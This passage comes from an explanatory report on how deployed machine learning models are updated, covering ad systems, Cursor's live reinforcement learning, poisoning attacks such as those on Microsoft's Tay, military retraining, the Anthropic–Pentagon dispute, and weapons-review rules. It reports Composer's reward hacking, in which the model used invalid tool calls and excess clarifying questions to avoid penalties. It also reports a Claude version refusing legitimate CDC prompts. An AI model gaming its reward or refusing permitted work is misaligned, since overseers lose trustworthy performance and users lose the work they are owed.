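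The system saves a full snapshot only once a day. Liu and colleagues had expected to need more frequent snapshots, but they estimated that with 1,000 servers and a daily failure rate of 0.01%, one server fails every ten days. With 15 million daily users, each failure would lose one day's feedback from about 15,000 of them. This is a good argument that daily snapshots are enough to handle server failures, but it doesn't cover a day of bad data, which would reach every server. The paper also doesn't describe any testing of updates before they move from the training copy to the live model.

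### Cursor's live training

Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model was handling over 400 million requests a day. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each of the model's actions a numerical reward and training makes highly rewarded behavior more likely.

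In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to show suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance and withhold the rest. The actual reward also accounts for the length of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

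Developers also have to define what counts as a rejection, since most users keep typing rather than explicitly reject a suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a public reconstruction of this kind of loop, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

The calculation behind each update assumes that the training examples came from the model it is updating. Once the weights change, the old examples no longer quite meet that assumption, so Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect fresh ones. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions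 rather than from writing better code.

In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. A program collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. Automatic test suites then check the new version, and Cursor releases it if the results show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours. In live comparisons, code edits stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

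| System | What changes | How often | Published check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ad model, 2013 | Weights that apply to the ads shown | As clicks and non-clicks arrive; no interval given | None for each update |
| Monolith, 2022 | Rows for users and items; the network | About every minute; daily | None for each update |
| Cursor Tab, 2025 | The language model's weights | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | None described |
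| Composer, 2026 | All of the language model's weights | As often as every 5 hours | Automatic test suites |

None of the four publications mentions a person approving each update, though a company may have approval steps it doesn't write about. Composer is the clearest 2026 example of a widely used language model whose weights change through use. It is a borderline case of online learning, because its weights stay fixed for hours at a time and each new version must pass a test before release. This process resembles a fraud team's retraining loop, run several times a day.

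Most language models don't learn continuously from live data. GitHub, for example, improves Copilot's edit suggestions through a series of model releases. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes extracting reusable lessons from a model's sessions with users and then training them into its weights, but this is a research method and not a product.

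### When the reward has a gap

Composer's training twice led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving its work. Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands called tool calls. In one case, engineers had originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so an invalid call let the model avoid the penalty on a task it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. An attempt with valid calls then earns −0.6 on average and an invalid call earns 0, so training favors the invalid call. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

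The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid the risk of a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of editing. Such questions are often the right response to a vague request, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Engineers noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

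Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to detect, because exploiting a flaw in a simulated test only raises the model's score, while real users complain. This seems right for failures that users can see. But if a programmer accepts code with a hidden security flaw, the model receives the same reward as it would for sound code, and the programmer may not find the flaw until many updates later.

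### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting happens because different tasks share weights. In the toy ad model, every click on the shoe ad also raises the weight for "marathon", which raises the estimate for every other ad shown beside that search. If only shoe ads run for a month, the other estimates can drift a long way because no new examples correct them. A language model has this problem on a much larger scale, because it uses the same weights for tax questions, poetry and Python.

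Some forgetting is useful in recommendation systems. Monolith deletes the rows of users and items that have been inactive for a set period, since rows for users who have left and for out-of-date videos mostly waste memory. A coding model can't discard an old programming language so easily, because users may still ask about it.

One remedy is to keep testing on old cases. *ESCROW* (2026) measured the effect on a business agent that improves by revising stored material, replaying four successive 15-day periods of real feedback with 210 cases each. Without a memory of the cases it had already fixed, the agent's success rate on historical cases fell from 0.857 to 0.7. Keeping the old cases did not noticeably hurt its results on new ones. The experiment shows that a series of individually sensible updates can undo earlier repairs, but it provides little evidence about how quickly a model would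 forget if its weights were updated instead.

Another remedy is to change less of the model. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested monitors that predict when a robot is about to fail. The adaptive version updated only the readout, the last part of the monitor, which turns internal signals into a warning score. It ranked failures better than a frozen monitor on four of five simulated test suites, but on the main suite the 95% confidence interval for the improvement reached zero. The adaptive version also beat the frozen one on recordings of real robot arms, where it did better than resetting and retraining the whole monitor in exploratory comparisons.

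Sometimes it is best not to update a model at all. When a factory adds a new product to its line, it needs a way to spot defects in that product, but the older products still look the same. *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?* (2026) therefore compares continued training with keeping the old detectors fixed. One continually trained method became more accurate on older products at first, then lost the gain as training went on. A single model trained on real images of all the products together outperformed the separate detectors on a standard set of factory images. These experiments assume that existing products never change in appearance. If a supplier switches to a shinier metal, for example, the old detector needs an update.

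### Poisoned input and Microsoft's Tay

People can damage a system that learns from the public by feeding it false data. With the fixed step size of 0.1, eleven fake clicks in a row would push the toy ad's estimate from 8.3% to just over 50%. Google's shrinking step sizes would make an established ad harder to manipulate, but a new ad would still be vulnerable because the system has to learn about new ads quickly to be useful.

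The usual cautionary example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Users got it to post racist and other offensive messages, and Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours. By then it had posted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

It's less clear that Tay was a failure of online learning. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reported that Tay's website promised "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025) quotes a passage in which Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that the company expected the AI to improve through wider interaction. Lee blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not explain how it worked. According to PCWorld, many people believed that users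 typed "repeat after me" followed by phrases that Tay then added to its vocabulary.

Tay could repeat a phrase on request through inference alone. Reusing the phrase later with someone else would require a lasting change, but that could be a stored list of phrases rather than a change to the model's weights. It is unclear from these accounts which of these happened. Tay is therefore weak evidence about what live training does to a model's weights, though it is good evidence that people will attack a public system within hours and that nobody can review 100 posts a minute.

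There are reasons to worry about live training besides Tay. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* argues that if a model updated after every piece of user feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist, and well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* calls routine weight updates a problem of trust as well as tooling, because teams also need answers on privacy, auditing and rollback. Composer's large batches and tests should limit any one user's effect, but they protect less against a large group whose feedback looks ordinary.

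### Data that the system creates

An online system influences the data it learns from. Suppose ad A has a true click rate of 5% and ad B has 8%, but B got few clicks early on by chance, so the model estimates its rate at 3%. A system that always shows the ad with the higher estimate will keep showing A. It collects more data on A but none on B, so it never corrects its estimate for B and loses an average of three clicks per 100 displays.

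The remedy is to explore by sometimes showing an ad that doesn't look best. If B gets 100 of 10,000 displays, it should receive about eight clicks, enough to suggest that 3% was too low. For this purpose, McMahan and colleagues developed an uncertainty score that takes little computation because it uses the same running totals that set the step sizes. They also tried to correct estimates that were systematically too high or low, but warned that, because of the feedback loop, such corrections have no theoretical guarantees without strong extra assumptions. Cursor Tab has the same problem because users can't accept a suggestion that the model withholds.

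The feedback is more direct when a model is trained to imitate its own output. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. Suppose 1% of programs in the original data use an unusual but valid style. A model learns this frequency exactly and writes 100 programs, which become the only training data for the next model. There is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none of them uses the style, in which case later models have no examples to learn it from. If the style survives, its frequency changes at random, and it could still disappear in a later round. After enough rounds only one style remains, and there is a 99% chance that the rare one has disappeared. Larger samples slow this process but don't stop it.

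Keeping the original data prevents this in the example. If original programs always make up half of the training set, the rare style can never fall below 0.5%. Adding model-written text to human text is therefore much safer than replacing the human text, as long as human text remains a substantial share of the mix.

Cursor's models also train on their own output, but the training takes into account how users respond to it, which adds information from outside the model. When users delete code, training makes the model less likely to produce it again instead of using it as an example to copy. This does more to prevent a gradual decline in code quality than to preserve variety, because users can't reward a solution that the model has stopped producing.

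### Is this self-modification?

Monolith updates its own live weights every minute, and the paper describing it doesn't mention anyone approving the updates. Its recommendations also determine much of the data used for the next update.

Even so, this is not autonomous self-modification, because the model, like the one in an automatic fraud pipeline, doesn't control how it is updated. Engineers set the step size, the objective, the update schedule and the rule for deleting old rows, and the model cannot alter them.

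Composer's broken tool calls are a borderline case. The engineers' filter discarded those examples, so the model's behavior affected which data the training program used, and training then made that behavior more common. But this can happen without any plan by the model if the reward happens to favor broken calls, and the engineers could stop it by changing the filter. A model that understood its training well enough to produce such examples in order to shape its next version would be much closer to choosing its own update, even without access to the training code.

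## How do armed forces update the models they use?

Armed forces rely mostly on offline retraining because a mistake can be serious. A navy that overlooks a mine, for example, can lose a ship. They record data during missions, train a new version elsewhere, test it and install it before a later mission. The main change they have sought in recent years is to make this process faster.

### One update, to the seabed and back

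The US Navy's Project AMMO retrains the models that help unmanned underwater vehicles find mines. The Navy began the project in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. According to Verdict, the existing models were inaccurate and slow to adapt to enemy attacks or changing environments. Much of the problem was ordinary drift. A Defense Innovation Unit official points out in Latent AI's *Faster Threat Detection* that the sea floor in the Red Sea looks different from the sea floor off Hawaii.

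ExecutiveBiz quotes Commander Eli Ford, a Navy manager, on one such update. During an exercise in fall 2023, the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and sent them back to the operators. An update of this kind could go as follows (the numbers are made up).

1. A vehicle surveys an unfamiliar stretch of seabed with side-scan sonar, which builds an image from the echoes of sound pulses. The installed model marks possible mines. The vehicle stores every image, including those in which the model found nothing.
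2. The crew recovers the vehicle and copies the recordings. Analysts label each object as a mine, a fishing trap, a rock or something else, and divers check the doubtful ones. In an exercise the crew knows where it laid the practice mines, so the labels include the ones the model missed.
3. Engineers on shore mix the new images with older ones and fine-tune the model. They keep the images of 40 practice mines out of the training data.
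4. On those 40 mines, the old model finds 24 and the new one finds 36. The engineers also run both on recordings from Hawaii, where the score drops from 38 out of 40 to 33. That is catastrophic forgetting, so they approve the new model only for the new area.
5. The crew loads the new weights, tries them on an object whose position it knows, and keeps the old weights for a rollback.

A score of 36 out of 40 leaves wide uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 96%. This is common with military data because examples can be scarce. While a payments company sees new fraud every day, a navy may have very few recordings of an enemy's latest mine.

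AMMO's engineers develop the models in the cloud and send them to the vehicles. According to Defense and Munitions, much of the gain in speed comes from separating software updates from hardware updates, so a new model no longer has to wait for changes to the vehicle.

### From six months to six days

The Navy reported that its new tools cut update time by 97% in the 2023 exercise, from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Domino Data Lab, one of the software companies on the project, reports a bigger improvement, with retraining falling from 12 months to 6 days and deployment to the vehicles from 6 months to 6 days. The accounts roughly agree on the new time but not on the old one. Domino sells the software, so the Navy's smaller figure is safer to use. Neither account's figures show how many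 more mines the updated models found.

The Navy has kept paying for Domino's work. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported an award that extended the work beyond mines. A later deal, worth about $100 million, is meant to help clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz. In Tom's Hardware, Domino's chief executive gave an example of why that requires retraining. He said the Navy might have vehicles in the Baltic trained on Russian mines and then need them to find Iranian ones.

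Tom's Hardware also describes operators correcting the models as the system operates, instead of sending data to a lab and waiting. This probably means that software detects failures while the vehicles are in use and people then quickly retrain the model and send out a new version, rather than that the vehicles learn at sea. That would match the other descriptions of AMMO, in which learning happens between missions.

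### Video from drones

Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017, used the same loop for video from surveillance drones. In the founding memo, Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, called for software to detect and classify objects in the footage, which analysts had until then done by watching it. He ordered a data-labelling effort and planned to add new algorithms to existing military systems in 90-day sprints. Under that plan, the models are trained between releases and do not change during flight.

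Ukraine has far more recent combat footage than most countries. In January 2026 its new defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a plan to let allies train models on it. According to OODA Loop's *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*, the data consists of systematically logged combat statistics and millions of hours of drone video. Ukraine opened access in March, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026).

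Fedorov said the labelled data includes millions of images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models*. That is very roughly 100 images per flight, and a tiny share of what the drones recorded. One million hours of video, sampled once a second, gives 3.6 billion frames, so even 3.6 million labelled images would be only one frame in a thousand. Euromaidan Press' headline, *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, indicates the scale of the collection, so people's time for labelling is probably scarcer than video.

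The platform supplies allies and companies with datasets, which Ukraine keeps updating, to train models for semi-autonomous weapons, including drones that can steer to a target without a pilot. People label the combat recordings after the flights and train the models elsewhere, so here too the learning happens between missions. Partners can improve their models with recordings from drones that never carried those models.

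Sharing the data also has a diplomatic purpose. Fedorov has called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations, and *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) treats it as a source of leverage for a country with few others. Its value to an ally depends on how similar the ally's own wars would be. Footage of Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields is excellent for training a model to detect those vehicles there, but a model for use at sea or in a desert would still need recordings from those settings.

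### A fighter jet that changed between flights

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments. In December 2022, developers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, loaded it with software that had previously flown only simulated jets, then made several flights over several days. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions the data from these flights as one of their main benefits.

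By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Over those flights the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software in under a year. That total doesn't measure how often they retrained the learned part, because engineers can retrain a network without changing any code, or rewrite thousands of lines around a network that stays the same.

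According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, the team began with defensive maneuvers and only later flew nose to nose against a crewed F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. An aircraft at that speed covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, leaving almost no time to notice a faulty software change. The published accounts describe developers changing the software and don't mention any learning in the air.

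### Why the learning waits until the mission is over

The biggest obstacle is probably the lack of reliable labels. In an exercise, the Navy can check its model against the mines it laid. In a war, a mine that the model misses leaves no record unless somebody else finds it or a ship hits it. If a vehicle trained on its own detections, it would treat its mistakes as correct answers and become more confident in them. Fraud systems have the same problem with the payments they block, but the payments they allow eventually get labels.

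A vehicle that learned on its own would be hard for people to check or correct, because its communications can be slow or jammed. Radio barely travels through seawater, so underwater vehicles often send data by sound. Over a link of 10 kilobits per second, a 100-megabyte model would take about 22 hours to send. Drones in the air have faster links, but an enemy can jam those links. If twenty vehicles started with the same model and learned separately for a week, they would also each have a different model by the end.

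Training also takes more computing than inference. As a rule of thumb, a training step on one image takes about three times as much computing as analyzing it. Suppose a vehicle can analyze 20 images a second and has to train on 100,000 images, ten times each. That would take about 42 hours of its processor's full capacity, which it also needs for detecting mines. Updating only a small part of the model, as with the robot failure monitors, takes much less computing but still requires labels.

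An enemy could deceive a system that learns from each inspection by laying 100 harmless objects of the same shape in a shipping lane. The system would become more confident with each inspection that the shape is safe, and the enemy could then lay real mines in the same casing. Decoys can also fool a fixed model, but they don't change how it classifies later objects. When retraining happens between missions, an analyst can first ask why 100 identical objects turned up in one place. Twitter users attacked Tay within hours for fun, and an army would have a much stronger motive to attack a system that learns during missions.

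Learning during a mission would undermine the earlier testing, as it would for any released model. An officer deciding where to send a ship could no longer rely on a test result such as 36 out of 40. Changes to the model may also require new testing under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, or a new legal review.

These reasons are much stronger for recognizing targets than for some other tasks. A drone with a damaged propeller can predict how it will move, measure how it actually moved a fraction of a second later, and adjust its controls. The labels arrive almost at once, the enemy has little influence over them, and the calculation can be small. If learning during missions becomes common, it will probably be used for control problems like this one before it is used to recognize mines or tanks.

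### What a faster update is worth

The argument for updating models quickly is that the enemy adapts too. If a model recognizes vehicles by their shape, the enemy can cover its vehicles with netting, and the model may be much less useful within days. Fedorov, as quoted by Steckler and Winter-Levy, wants Ukraine to outperform Russia "in every technological cycle".

The longer an armed force takes to update a model, the less of the time the model is up to date. Suppose the enemy changes its methods every D days, and it takes L days after each change to field a model that can cope with it. If L is smaller than D, the model in use is up to date for a fraction 1 − L/D of the time. If L is larger, the fraction is zero, because the enemy changes its methods again before each update arrives.

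| Delay before the new model arrives | Enemy changes every 90 days | Every 30 days | Every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 days | 93% | 80% | 14% |
| 1 day | 99% | 97% | 86% |

The Navy's old six-month process would fail in all three cases, and the six-day process would do well unless the enemy changed every week. The improvement from AMMO therefore looks very valuable, though the calculation exaggerates its value because an out-of-date model usually still catches something and some enemy changes don't affect the model at all. The calculation also assumes that people notice each change immediately.

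The last row suggests that armed forces can get most of the benefit without learning during missions. If a team near the front can collect recordings in the evening, label the important ones and install a new model by the next evening, then learning in flight could add at most 14 percentage points, even against an enemy that changes weekly. However, one of the easiest ways to save a day is to test less, and a bad new model can be worse than an outdated one.

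### Commercial models within 30 days

The Pentagon also buys general-purpose language models but doesn't train them. When a company releases a new version, the Pentagon replaces the old one. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to make the latest models available within 30 days of their public release and to treat this as a primary criterion when buying models. The order is in an AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), as the government has called the Department of Defense since September 2025.

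Hegseth's memo calls for feedback from users "within days not years" and for updates that come faster than the enemy can adapt. He accepts more safety risk, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo also sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law, and it lists testing and certification rules among the possible obstacles to remove.

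Thirty days is an aim, and the memo gives no results. It is also a short time to find subtle faults, less than half the length of Ant International's live comparison of fraud models. A military user who asks a language model to summarize intelligence reports, for example, may never discover what the summary omitted. But by the time a model has been public for a month, many users have looked for its more obvious faults. None of these updates involves a model learning while it is in the field.

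The memo also told officials to write "any lawful use" into the Department's AI contracts, because Hegseth wanted models without supplier restrictions on lawful military uses. This requirement led to a dispute with Anthropic.

### Who controls the next version of Claude?

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to Anthropic, the work included intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until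 February 27, 2026, to drop them, and it refused the day before. In early March he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon ordered its products removed within 180 days.

Much of the case turned on whether a supplier can change a model that the military is already using. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Department's main justification, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior in the middle of a military operation. He also warned of "drift", by which he meant that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. (This differs from the usual meaning, where the world changes and the model doesn't.)

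Anthropic answered with evidence about how updates work, and the government did not rebut it. The table draws on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

| Part of the process | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Data and training for a new version | Anthropic |
| Tests before military use | Cloud providers and the Department |
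| Weights after installation | Nobody changes them, and Anthropic has no access |
| Limits on use | A contract, which Anthropic can't enforce by technical means |

Anthropic also can't see what military users type. To change Claude's behavior, it has to train a new model, which replaces the old one entirely after passing the tests. On August 27 the judge, Rita Lin, struck down the designation under one of the laws. She found that the government had backed away from its claim about access to deployed models and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She concluded that the real motive was to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, and noted that the Department was free to buy from someone else.

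On September 25, however, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the law to cover the risk that anyone might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had said that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the military can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The majority also took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

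Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" more narrowly, as deliberate and deceptive subversion, and did not think the law was meant for a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

The majority has a point about updates. Fixed weights protect the military from a sudden change only while it keeps the same version, which under Hegseth's own policy would be a matter of months. Whoever trains the next version can make it more likely to refuse certain requests, and a test may not include those requests. Something like this happened by accident in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court in California found no sign of malice, but the refusals interfered with legitimate work.

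The same argument applies to every company that trains models for the military, so replacing Anthropic with a competitor would give the competitor the same influence over the next version. The competitor may have agreed to "any lawful use", but a contract doesn't show what is in the weights. The Department could reduce the risk from any supplier by testing models better, keeping an older version ready and being able to switch companies quickly, which Hegseth also asks for in his memo. It could go further by training its own versions from a model whose weights it holds, but it would then need the data, computing and staff to keep up with commercial releases. The designation makes more sense if Anthropic is unusually likely to use its influence against the military, but the evidence for that in the California case was thin. The Department's main example was an executive who had questioned a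 contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already told the Department that the company did not object to that use.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would let the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the September ruling stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

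## What do the rules require when an approved model changes?

Regulators and armed forces approve a machine learning system based on evidence about one tested version, and an update produces a different version. With many products, engineers can argue that a small change has small effects. A new handle on a scalpel, for example, doesn't affect the blade. The argument is weaker for a trained model, because one round of training can change every weight. As the mine-hunting example showed, a model retrained for one place can get worse in another.

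Rules can freeze the approved version, require a new review of each changed version, or allow a range of future changes to be approved in advance. US weapons policy relies mostly on new tests and reviews. US medical regulation and the EU's AI Act also allow approval in advance.

### Retesting an autonomous weapon

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive covers both kinds, but not cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles, such as one that only looks for mines.

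After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change needs "appropriate" testing to check that critical safety features still work as well as before. Testers must also look for new operating states. An operating state is a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole weapon again.

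The directive doesn't mention machine learning by name. Its list of possible causes of failure includes coding errors and decoys but not faulty retraining. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) traces that list back to the 2012 version. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives machine learning as an example of something that can change a system's operating state and therefore require new tests.

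This reading is sensible, but an engineer could dispute it. Suppose a drone has four states: searching, tracking, waiting for permission and attacking. Retraining its image recognition keeps all four and changes only which objects move the drone from searching to tracking. Retraining is still a change to the system, so some testing is required under either reading, but the choice between them could determine whether that means an afternoon of simulation or weeks on a test range.

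The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is more specific about models. Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train a model, and which tests follow. Testers must keep separate test data that the developers never see, including conditions unlike those in the training data. They must also detect drift promptly and support a return to earlier versions. According to the manual, training twice on the same data can produce different models, so approving the data is not enough.

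However, the manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until the Pentagon has more mature ways of testing them. The Pentagon's most detailed rules on testing updates therefore don't cover a language-model agent that edits its own instructions.

These rules require officials to verify, before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior, so a weapon that nobody could update would fail.

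### When retraining needs senior approval

Many autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before they enter service. Some defensive weapons are exempt, such as operator-supervised weapons that shoot down missiles aimed at a crewed ship.

In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies asked whether a weapon would have to go through this process again every time it was retrained. He noted that no part of the Department had attempted the review, and warned that repeating it for each update could make an already difficult requirement impossible to meet. He proposed that officials instead evaluate the retraining process, including how developers produce new training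 data and test updates. Officials would also list the new features that would require another review. Allen compared this to how the car industry handles software updates.

Under the 2023 revision of the directive, a modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside what officials approved. Retraining a model on more pictures of the same tanks in the same desert probably wouldn't require new approval, while adding trucks to its targets probably would. It's less clear whether retraining it on pictures of tanks in snow would, because that depends on how broadly the original approval described the environment.

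Officials can therefore do much of what Allen proposed by writing a broad approval, but the directive doesn't require them to approve a retraining process and doesn't define how much change is "substantial". The armed service that owns the weapon also has a lot of influence, because the Pentagon working group that advises on whether a weapon needs the review does so only when a service asks. One useful safeguard is that an updated weapon is compared with the version officials approved, not the version before the update, so a service shouldn't be able to move far from the approved weapon through a series of small updates.

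The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the separate testing requirements still apply. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver.

### The 2026 revision

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued on June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. The memorandum also requires a review every year because AI is changing so quickly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The Pentagon issued the original in 2012, the year Scharre (2023) says the deep learning revolution began, and took more than ten years to add requirements that reflected that revolution.

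Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a fast revision would weaken the tests, and asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it fielded weapons sooner, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). His concern is reasonable because Hegseth's January memo listed testing rules among the possible obstacles to remove. But an annual review could also give the Pentagon a regular chance to clarify how the rules apply to retraining.

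Outsiders can't easily judge how well the 2023 rules worked. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the Department as "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons the review process had covered. Congress was also considering its own instructions. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a House committee's draft defense bill would require the Pentagon to update the directive but give it more discretion than the Senate version, and it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the new rules. Neither these accounts nor NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, which covered the dispute before the September deadline, gives new wording on retraining, so it's unclear whether the revision closes the gap that Allen identified.

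### Can lawyers review a weapon that learns?

A legal review is separate from testing and determines whether an armed force may use a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a country that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it conducts similar reviews under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires these reviews for modifications as well as new weapons.

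Article 36 doesn't specify when a changed weapon becomes a new one. In a 2006 guide, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises countries to review a weapon again if they modify it after it has passed. In principle, this works for offline retraining, because lawyers can examine each version before anyone uses it. But a weapon that learns during a mission would change after the lawyers had finished their review.

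Some of these weapons could perhaps pass a single review that covered the learning process and its limits. Lawyers already accept weapons whose effects vary, such as artillery. Shells scatter, but a reviewer can judge the pattern without knowing where each one will land. If a missile learned only to correct its steering for wind, engineers could likewise cap the correction and lawyers could consider the worst case.

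The comparison with artillery fails if the weapon learns what to attack. Suppose a drone makes 1,000 test attacks without choosing a wrong target. By a standard rule of thumb, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. This limit applies only to the tested version under similar conditions. If the drone updates its target recognition after 50 real attacks, the original tests no longer put any limit on its error rate.

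Repeating the review after each update would restore the evidence but remove most of the benefit of learning in use. A drone that updated ten times a day would need 10,000 test attacks a day to keep the same level of evidence. Even if a simulator could run that many, the lawyers would still need time to review the results. In practice, the drone would have to save its updates until people had checked them, which amounts to offline retraining.

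Critics can also argue that nobody can lawfully approve such a weapon, since a reviewer can't assess behavior that doesn't exist yet. The argument seems right for a weapon with no limits on how it learns to choose targets, but it is too broad as an objection to all learning, because it would also rule out the missile that corrects for wind.

### The Red Cross, China and the UN talks

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit where and when armed forces can use the rest, and against which targets. The first ban doesn't depend on whether a weapon learns, but a weapon that changed its own criteria for identifying targets during an attack would have great difficulty meeting the standard.

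China mentions learning directly in a 2022 paper for the UN talks, which lists five features of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout a task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and evolve. China uses "evolve" to mean that a weapon learns from its environment and expands its abilities in a way "exceeding human expectations".

The paper's ban seems to cover only weapons that have all five features, so a weapon that learned new ways to find targets but had an off switch could be acceptable. On this reading, the ban would prohibit very little that anyone plans to build, because few armed forces would want a weapon they couldn't stop. The phrase "human expectations" is also vague, because a developer who expected a weapon to learn almost anything could say that nothing it learned was a surprise.

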